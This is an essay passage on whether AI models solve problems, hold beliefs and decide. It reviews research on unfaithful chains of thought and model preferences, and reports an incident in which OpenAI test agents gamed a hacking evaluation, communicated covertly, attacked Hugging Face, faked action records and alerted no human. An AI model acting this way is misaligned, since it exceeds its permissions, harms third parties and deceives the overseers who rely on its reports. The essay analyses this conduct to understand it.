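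However, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened before publication. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in the October release came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

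It is also unclear who chose the October problems. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that they suggested the model had, and that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the model can set its own problems, which Rapaport thought a calculator would need to do to come closer to thinking, although a model could produce thousands of questions without finding any of them worth asking.

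### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation behind a single token is limited, so it can't contain a long proof. A "reasoning model" therefore writes a chain of thought before its answer. Because the earlier text is part of the input for each new token, the model can use a result it wrote a thousand words earlier, much as a person uses scrap paper.

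Developers train models to write useful chains of thought partly by giving them problems with answers that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the tokens in its better attempts more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two attempts out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Over many problems, patterns that tend to lead to right answers, such as rechecking a step, become more common. But a correct answer gets the same reward whether the steps leading to it were good or bad.

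Repeated attempts also help after training. If each independent attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. This is useful only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded, and in mathematics the proof checker Lean can do this automatically. Epoch AI's system let a model run code, test its proof and revise it until the proof passed or the budget ran out.

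This is more than guessing until something works, because there are far too many possible proofs for blind guessing to find a valid one. People also try ideas and abandon most of them. A random jolt may repair a clock, as in Ryle's example, but no one would expect six jolts to repair six clocks. Luck is similarly unlikely to explain why Astra solved one of Epoch AI's problems six times out of six.

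### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

A chain of thought reads like the remarks of Newell and Simon's students, who thought aloud as they worked, but it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. The model that added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, although it had added the numbers a different way.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In these cases, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and R1's only 39 per cent. Chains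 that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results are good evidence that a chain of thought can omit something that affected the answer, but weaker evidence that the written steps do nothing. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it can't produce a long proof that way. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly distinguish chains of thought that rationalise an answer from chains that do some of the computing. When a task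 was hard enough to need the second kind, models struggled to hide what they were doing. In hard mathematics, then, the written steps are probably part of how the model finds the answer.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its models reached their most famous results by a procedure like a mathematician's. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, not the original. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the October release included ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A summary written afterwards can't show what procedure the model followed.

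### Apple's tests with the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero with larger towers. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference.

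Alex Lawsen used a Claude model to help write a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he later described as something of a joke, though some of its points were serious. Models sometimes stopped listing moves, writing that the full list would be too long, and they could write a short program that listed the moves for 15 discs. Another of Apple's puzzles, about crossing a river, included versions that have no solution, and the researchers had counted it as a failure when models didn't solve them.

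The objection about length is only partly convincing. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for ten discs needs roughly 10,000 tokens, and Apple allowed up to 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reports that models still struggled at around eight discs when allowed to work in stages. The same models easily solved large versions of the river puzzle once the researchers removed the impossible ones.

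Small errors can account for much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. At 99 per cent, it has almost no chance. To avoid such mistakes, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made a separate request to a language model for each move and took a vote among several answers. Their system completed the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. But they had supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

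This evidence doesn't settle whether a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Someone who explains how to move the smaller discs aside, shift the largest and put the others back has solved the puzzle, even if she would lose track by move 400. By that standard, Apple's test mostly measured how reliably the models carried out a solution. But a model that gives this explanation may be repeating one of many published solutions. The unit distance proof is better evidence that a model can solve problems, because there was no existing solution to repeat.

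### From solving problems to having beliefs

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that such achievements show much more. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that advanced language models have beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. They don't start with a theory of the mind or with how the models work. They start with everyday observations, such as that a model answers questions and makes suggestions, and then use what they take to be plausible connections between mental abilities. Answering a question suggests knowing something, for example, and knowing something implies believing it. Applied to mathematics, the argument is roughly this:

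1. Language models solve problems.
2. Whatever solves problems has beliefs and goals.
3. Therefore, language models have beliefs and goals.

Cappelen and Dever set aside consciousness. They also reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting the next word. Describing a system's simplest operations doesn't show that nothing more is going on, just as saying that a brain is only cells firing doesn't show this about a brain. This seems right, but it answers an objection without adding evidence for their view.

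The argument has the same form as Hauser's argument about his calculator, and both may use "solve" in two senses. If "solve" means producing the result, a valid proof shows that a model has solved a problem, but the second premise is false, since a bypass can solve a traffic problem without believing anything. The second premise is plausible if "solve" means the whole activity of understanding a question and trying to answer it, but a correct proof doesn't by itself establish that a model has done that.

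Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say a model answers questions aren't speaking loosely or metaphorically. They may well be right, but the difficulty remains, because "The model solved it" can be literally true in the thinner sense.

A better defence of the first premise would rest on what a model does between receiving the question and answering it. Astra worked on one of Epoch AI's problems for 15 hours before it found a counterexample. During such a run, a model records what it has established, drops approaches that fail and keeps working on the same statement. This looks much more like trying to solve a problem than anything a bypass does. A functionalist could reasonably say that some of the model's states play the roles of beliefs and goals. But this argument depends on the process and very little on the verb "solve". Cappelen and Dever say their approach isn't functionalist,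 so they may not want to use this defence.

A critic might still say, with Dretske, that the model's symbols mean nothing to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) suggests an answer. Cappelen and Dever argue that what an imaginary credit-scoring network's scores mean depends partly on the network's causal history, in this case its training on assessments by human experts. Similarly, a language model's word "prime" might be about prime numbers because the model's use of the word derives from mathematicians' use. The model's words would then have meaning even if no user interpreted them. It is less clear that the meaning would be the model's own, since it would still come from people.

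### Van Rooij's case against inferring cognition from performance

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue against inferring how a system thinks from what it does. Even if human thinking produces a certain behaviour, something else that produces it may not think as people do. A sundial and a quartz watch can show the same time, but studying one wouldn't explain how the other works.

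Van Rooij and colleagues also prove that no feasible method can be relied on to produce a system that behaves as people do by learning from examples of human behaviour. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of features used to describe them, and 60 yes-or-no features already give more than 10<sup>18</sup>. The proof assumes a widely held conjecture about computation, and it applies even if the system has to match people only slightly better than chance. The researchers conclude that existing systems are at best "decoys", which look human-like without being so.

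Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the behaviour to be learned. In effect, it allows for behaviour with no helpful pattern, whereas human behaviour has much structure that a learning method might exploit. This seems a serious problem for the proof. The result also has little bearing on mathematics, because a model can prove a theorem without behaving like a person in any other respect.

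The point about inferring thought from behaviour is stronger, and it is a good reason not to conclude that a model follows a mathematician's procedure just because both arrive at a proof. But Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence. Evidence doesn't have to rule out every alternative, and we can't do that for other people either.

Models are different because much of what they write has a ready explanation other than thought. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human text, so they would sound thoughtful whether or not they thought. This explains a fluent remark about feelings quite well, but not a correct proof that nobody had written before, unless imitating mathematicians closely enough to find new proofs is itself a way of doing mathematics.

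Mathematicians often make progress by combining other people's ideas, and a language model can solve a problem in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra, including the existence of a kind of mathematical group that researchers had long sought. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. One of the 2019 paper's authors nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". A sceptic can object that the ideas in such results were often already in print, but that is a reason to cite the earlier papers rather than to deny that Astra solved the problem.

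### Who gets the credit

Another of the August results, on how tightly balls can be packed in high-dimensional spaces, relied on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller said that OpenAI had in effect plagiarised his work. He blamed the company, and it would have been odd to blame Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation, but that OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. A person who solves a problem normally gets the credit for the idea and also answers for its faults, whereas here the company answers for the faults of proofs credited to the model.

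A similar separation arises in patent law, which covers devices but not theorems. In the United States, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, and courts define conception as the "formation in the mind of the inventor" of a definite and permanent idea of it. Someone who only builds the device to the inventor's instructions isn't an inventor. If a machine produced the complete idea, either the idea formed in the machine's mind or, it seems, nobody conceived the invention.

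The computer scientist Stephen Thaler said that his AI system, DABUS, had invented a food container and a flashing emergency light on its own. He applied for patents in several countries and named DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court rejected his applications because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. It said that it didn't need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), and added that owning DABUS didn't entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced.

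Both courts interpreted statutes about who can count as an inventor, and neither found that DABUS was incapable of inventing anything. The British judges took Thaler's account of what DABUS had done as given. The American court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI. The British court said the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

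The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. The office asked whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention, using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. In November 2025, it replaced that guidance with a simpler version. The USPTO now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or software, and asks whether a person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

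The guidance works well if an engineer has an idea and uses a model to refine it. It is harder to apply if someone types in a problem, leaves, and comes back to a finished invention. That person doesn't seem to have conceived anything, because recognising a good idea isn't the same as forming it. By the same standard, the OpenAI researchers who left a model to work on the unit distance problem didn't conceive the disproof. An invention made this way might have no legal inventor, even though an engineer who had thought of the same device would have qualified easily.

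## Whether AI agents decide what to do

A model's proof has no effect until somebody reads it, but an AI agent's output often takes effect before anyone has read it, because a program carries out the instructions it contains. An agent also has to settle what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, whereas a proof shows that something is true. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and it is natural to say that they decided to.

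### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model, some tools and an ordinary program that connects them. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a train from Leeds to Norwich on Friday for less than £60. The program then runs a loop:

1. It gives the model a text containing general instructions, the request, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes more text, one token at a time. This usually includes some chain of thought and ends with either a request to use a tool, such as a timetable search, or a final answer.
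3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the record.
4. The program goes back to the first step. It continues until the model gives a final answer, the budget of time or computing runs out, or somebody stops it.

The smallest event that might count as a decision is the selection of a token. Suppose the model has written "I'll look for the" and gives "direct" a probability of 0.6 and "cheapest" a probability of 0.3. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. This is selecting in Moor's narrow sense, like picking a card for a magician, and nothing at this step compares one train with another. Most draws make little difference, because the agent would run the same search whether it wrote "look for" or "find". When a draw determines what happens next, the agent resembles a person who settles a close question by tossing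 a weighted coin.

Requesting a tool is a better candidate for a decision, because the request settles what happens next and often follows text that compares the alternatives. Adopting a plan is a better candidate still. If the agent writes that it will try direct trains first and split tickets if those cost too much, the plan stays in the record, and the model reads it again in every later round. The plan can then restrict what the agent considers later, as people's intentions do, whereas Samuel's checkers program started afresh at each turn.

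Finally, the agent may stop searching and report that no such train exists. This differs from running out of budget, which ends the run regardless of what the model has written.

A plan consists of tool requests and other text, all made up of tokens. Cappelen and Dever's reply about brain cells also applies to the objection that an agent therefore only ever draws tokens at random.

### The attack on Hugging Face

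OpenAI let three outside researchers study the attack, two from METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and, with a lot of help from AI, analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), says METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

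The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Each had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string of data, and none was supposed to communicate with the others. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this joint effort.

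Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret string for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. According to METR, they held back because they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one, and some warned newcomers not to look at the string in case the scorer noticed.

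This is good evidence that something in the agents played the role of a belief. The check didn't exist, so it can't explain what they did, and the explanation has to mention how they represented the scorer. McCarthy's thermostat can also be wrong, but only about one thing, and it can respond in only one way. The agents combined their mistake with other information and acted on it in many ways.

### Which motives the investigators found

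METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Early reports had given a simpler motive. A month earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR's best evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. AI systems read the transcripts and labelled each with every motive they detected.

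| Apparent motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The numbers add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four motives. Fortune's account fits 89 of the 100 agents, and METR's fits 97. When the AI systems had to name one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and said it hadn't had time to check the labels carefully. Its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been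 testing, and METR admitted that it would have been hard to notice if that model had misled it.

Fortune also wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The transcripts are evidence against the first half of this, because agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. One noted this about the attack, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another, in METR's paraphrase, called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request data. One objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the email wasn't sent. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that did.

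Some of the text looks very much like deliberation. One agent set up an experiment that might have helped the others learn more about the scorer but could have spoiled its own task. It put the chance that the experiment would be useful at under 5 per cent and the risk at perhaps more than 20 per cent, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. Another agreed to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put this off for two hours. When a third agent pressed it to keep its word, it wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that fairness and the benefit to the others favoured going ahead. METR couldn't confirm whether it ran the experiment.

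The General Problem Solver had one main goal at a time, with no competing goals. The reluctant agent had its own task, a promise and a request from others, and these conflicted. Its remark about its gut is weak evidence of any feeling, since the model learned from human writing. The first agent's calculations are better evidence of weighing, because they changed what it did.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

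That assumes the sums led to the change. Anthropic's experiments with hints showed that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. A model may also settle on an answer before it writes any reasons, and the reasons may then make no difference.

Several recent papers suggest that AI agents do decide what to do. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which a language model writing verse selected a rhyme before it wrote the line leading up to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a way to read an answer from a network's activations, the numbers passing through it, before the chain of thought begins. The researchers averaged the activations from cases where the model went on to give one answer, then subtracted the average from cases where it gave another. This difference predicted the model's answers in other cases. When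 the researchers pushed the activations in that direction, the model changed its answer, so the pattern helped to produce the answer.

When the push led to a wrong answer, the model still wrote reasons for it. Sometimes the reasons relied on false statements, sometimes the conclusion didn't follow from them, and quite often they had both faults.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a later turning point. They measured how likely each answer was after each step of the reasoning. Typically, the model's favoured answer changed for a while and then became stable, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps didn't change that answer's probability. Stopping the model at that point shortened its reasoning by up to 55 per cent and hardly affected its performance. On this evidence, the early steps may help determine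 the answer even when the later ones don't.

Researchers also disagree about how much such measurements show. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, but does not claim that what it measures controls the final answer.

If the answer often does come before the stated reasons, that would be a good reason to distrust them, but not to deny that the model decided. A judge who knows how she will rule before she starts writing her judgment has still decided the case. Mele's account separates the moment of deciding from any deliberation, so a decision doesn't need reasons written out in advance.

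These experiments also mainly concern deciding what is true, as when the student chose between two blurred pictures. An agent can't decide everything it will do in advance, because much of it depends on results it hasn't seen. The agent looking for a train, for example, can't choose the 10.15 before it has the timetable. But it could choose a general approach before writing any reasons for it. METR says that many agents joined some part of the group's work without deliberating much about whether this would help with their own tasks, so their reasons for attacking Hugging Face may be less informative than those of the agent that called off its experiment.

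### Whether models have stable preferences

A person who decides what to do normally wants something. If a model's preferences changed with every rewording of a question, it would be hard to say that its actions reflected what it wanted.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do have coherent preferences. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers treated the utility of an outcome (roughly, how much the model values it) as varying around an average. For an outcome *x*, the average is *μ<sub>x</sub>* and the typical size of the variation is *σ<sub>x</sub>*. Then:

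Chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*)/√(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²))

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a variation of 0.6, while another outcome has an average of 0.4 and a variation of 0.8. The difference between the averages is 0.6, and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64), or 1. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should choose the parrot 73 per cent of the time. If both variations doubled, this would fall to 62 per cent. The researchers found the averages and variations that best fitted some of a model's actual choices, then tested how well these values predicted its other choices.

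The predictions improved as the models became larger. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, in which they preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. These occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of the trios tested. A model that chose at random would produce them in a quarter of trios, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

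Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This result attracted particular attention.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the way the question was asked had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, in pairs, on a scale from preferring one side to preferring the other. The model favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had one.

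Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions about values and changed only the format, for example by listing the answer options in reverse order. This often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that the researchers had rewritten to express different cultural values. Many of the ratings changed when the researchers asked for an explanation first, although the letters were the same.

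The result about lives is a serious problem for Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o has deep biases about nationality. It doesn't prove that the model had no preference, since a person with a bias might also tick "No preference" if the form allowed it. But forced choices are no longer enough evidence of a hidden bias. Mazeika and colleagues did ask each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This prevents a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference, but it also makes the model look more consistent than it is on any one occasion.

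Both papers may be partly right. A model could consistently prefer saving a life to receiving a parrot but have no settled view about which country's lives to save. Similarly, a shopper who buys the middle-priced of three wines might have bought the cheapest if the shop had stocked only two, but she still decided which bottle to buy. Deciding seems to require some preference at the time, though perhaps not one that would stay the same whenever the available options changed.

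The models in these papers are also much older than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many of those agents kept trying to get a passing score for days, even as one approach after another failed, and a questionnaire can't show this kind of persistence. However, the aim came with the task, and even this aim wasn't fixed, since some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others.

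### Apes, actors and quasi-beliefs

People have overestimated other minds on similar evidence before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and many people were impressed when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed for the water and then for the bird.

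The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. A simpler explanation than language use was that Nim kept signing until somebody gave him what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think research on scheming repeats these mistakes. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using the website and did the browsing. In other studies, researchers told a model to pursue one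 goal, let it discover a second, and reported that it sometimes pursued the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another was better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the July attack. No researcher wrote a story that invited the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR counted how many took part. But the attack wasn't a controlled experiment. The agents were already taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards, so a sceptic could say they were following an instruction to break into software and took it further than anyone intended.

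Summerfield and colleagues would allow psychological words under certain conditions. They say, for instance, that a system deceives someone only if it gives false information while keeping an accurate representation of the truth to itself. Some of the agents came close to meeting this condition. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the record of an action differ from what happened, and one agent wrote of creating a "sanitized fake trajectory". The agents described what they were really doing in their chains of thought. The cases METR saw were only small tests, though, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

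A different objection comes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, who describe what language models do as role play. Summerfield and colleagues use this idea to question whether a model can "pretend", since it can take on many characters and may have no identity of its own to conceal. They compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster. He may threaten people on stage, but we learn little from this about what he wants or how he will behave at home.

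Comparing a model to an actor gives a good reason not to infer the model's lasting character from one performance, but a weaker reason to think that nobody decides anything. An actor improvising as a gangster has to choose what the gangster does next, even though he doesn't share the gangster's desires. An agent's actions also have real effects, and the people affected wouldn't care much whether it was playing a role.

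The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to use psychological terms for AI models without settling whether the models really have beliefs and desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires are defined in the same way. On this proposal, the agents quasi-believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, whether or not they really believed it. Chalmers has also argued that researchers should try to interpret what happens inside AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires.

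Quasi-beliefs are useful for describing what the agents did, and they are close to the beliefs Dennett would ascribe using the intentional stance. But Dennett thought that being predictable in this way is all there is to believing, whereas Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. The drawback is that Block's lookup table would also have quasi-beliefs if behaviour were the only test. If "quasi-decide" worked the same way, it would apply to the table as well as to Samuel's program.

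In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and colleagues take a more practical approach and defend giving language models the behavioural experiments that psychologists designed for people. Psychologists study a person's habits of reasoning without first settling what a mind is, and a psychological term can similarly name a pattern in how a model responds under different conditions. This approach conflicts less with Summerfield and colleagues' advice than it might seem to. Terrace also took the question about apes seriously and answered it by counting, and Summerfield and colleagues praise another of Hagendorff's papers, on deception, for its careful statistical testing.

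### "It decided to" and "the process output"

One agent wrote that its task was impossible, that its peers were attacking Hugging Face and that it should continue. An overseer could have said that the agent decided to keep attacking Hugging Face, or that the process output commands directed at Hugging Face's servers.

The first description lets us predict commands that the agent hasn't yet written. If the agent decided to attack Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, it should lose interest when it finds that Hugging Face has nothing to do with the test. The agent that organised much of the group's cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in the test, and METR says that it appeared to lose interest after other agents found no connection. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so this only weakly confirms the prediction.

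If an agent is pursuing an aim, it should also try another route when one is blocked. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI erased the messages earlier agents had left each other by replacing the shared system that held them. It then restarted its tests. Less than a day after the first of the new agents in METR's data began to run, some had again found an unauthorised way to communicate.

Saying that "the process output" something is almost no help in predicting what an agent will do, because everything a computer does is the output of some process. The description becomes useful once it includes which model was running, what text it had received and how its developers had trained it. The overseer might then expect a small change in the messages to alter what an agent did, as changes of format altered the answers in Khan and colleagues' surveys. She might also expect copies of the same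 model to behave alike. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent soon joined in. That much agreement among people who had each made up their own minds might suggest that they had a good reason, but it is much weaker evidence of one when the agents are copies of a few models reading the same messages.

Someone who says that an agent "decided to" do something may expect it to be like a person in other ways. A colleague who says that a plan is unethical will often refuse to take part or tell somebody about it. The agents' ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, and none of them told a human, so an overseer who relied on them to report each other would have heard nothing. She might also take the agents' stated reasons as the whole explanation, or blame the agents and overlook OpenAI, which had given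 them impossible tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The other description is also risky, because it can make each incident look like a separate fault, to be fixed by blocking the command that the process shouldn't have output. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. An overseer who only repaired faults would not change whatever made the agents look for them.

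OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This cautious wording attributes goals to the tasks and leaves open what the agents wanted. But anyone trying to prevent another attack needs to know whether the agents were after the scorer, the answers or something else.

To help settle that, researchers could rerun the test in a sealed copy of the same environment and tell half the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only whether the secret string is correct. If those agents submitted the string without attacking the copy of Hugging Face, while the others attacked it, that would be much stronger evidence for the motive METR ascribed to them than their transcripts are. If both groups attacked it equally often, "it decided to attack Hugging Face to learn about the scorer" would probably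 be wrong, however often the agents had given that reason.
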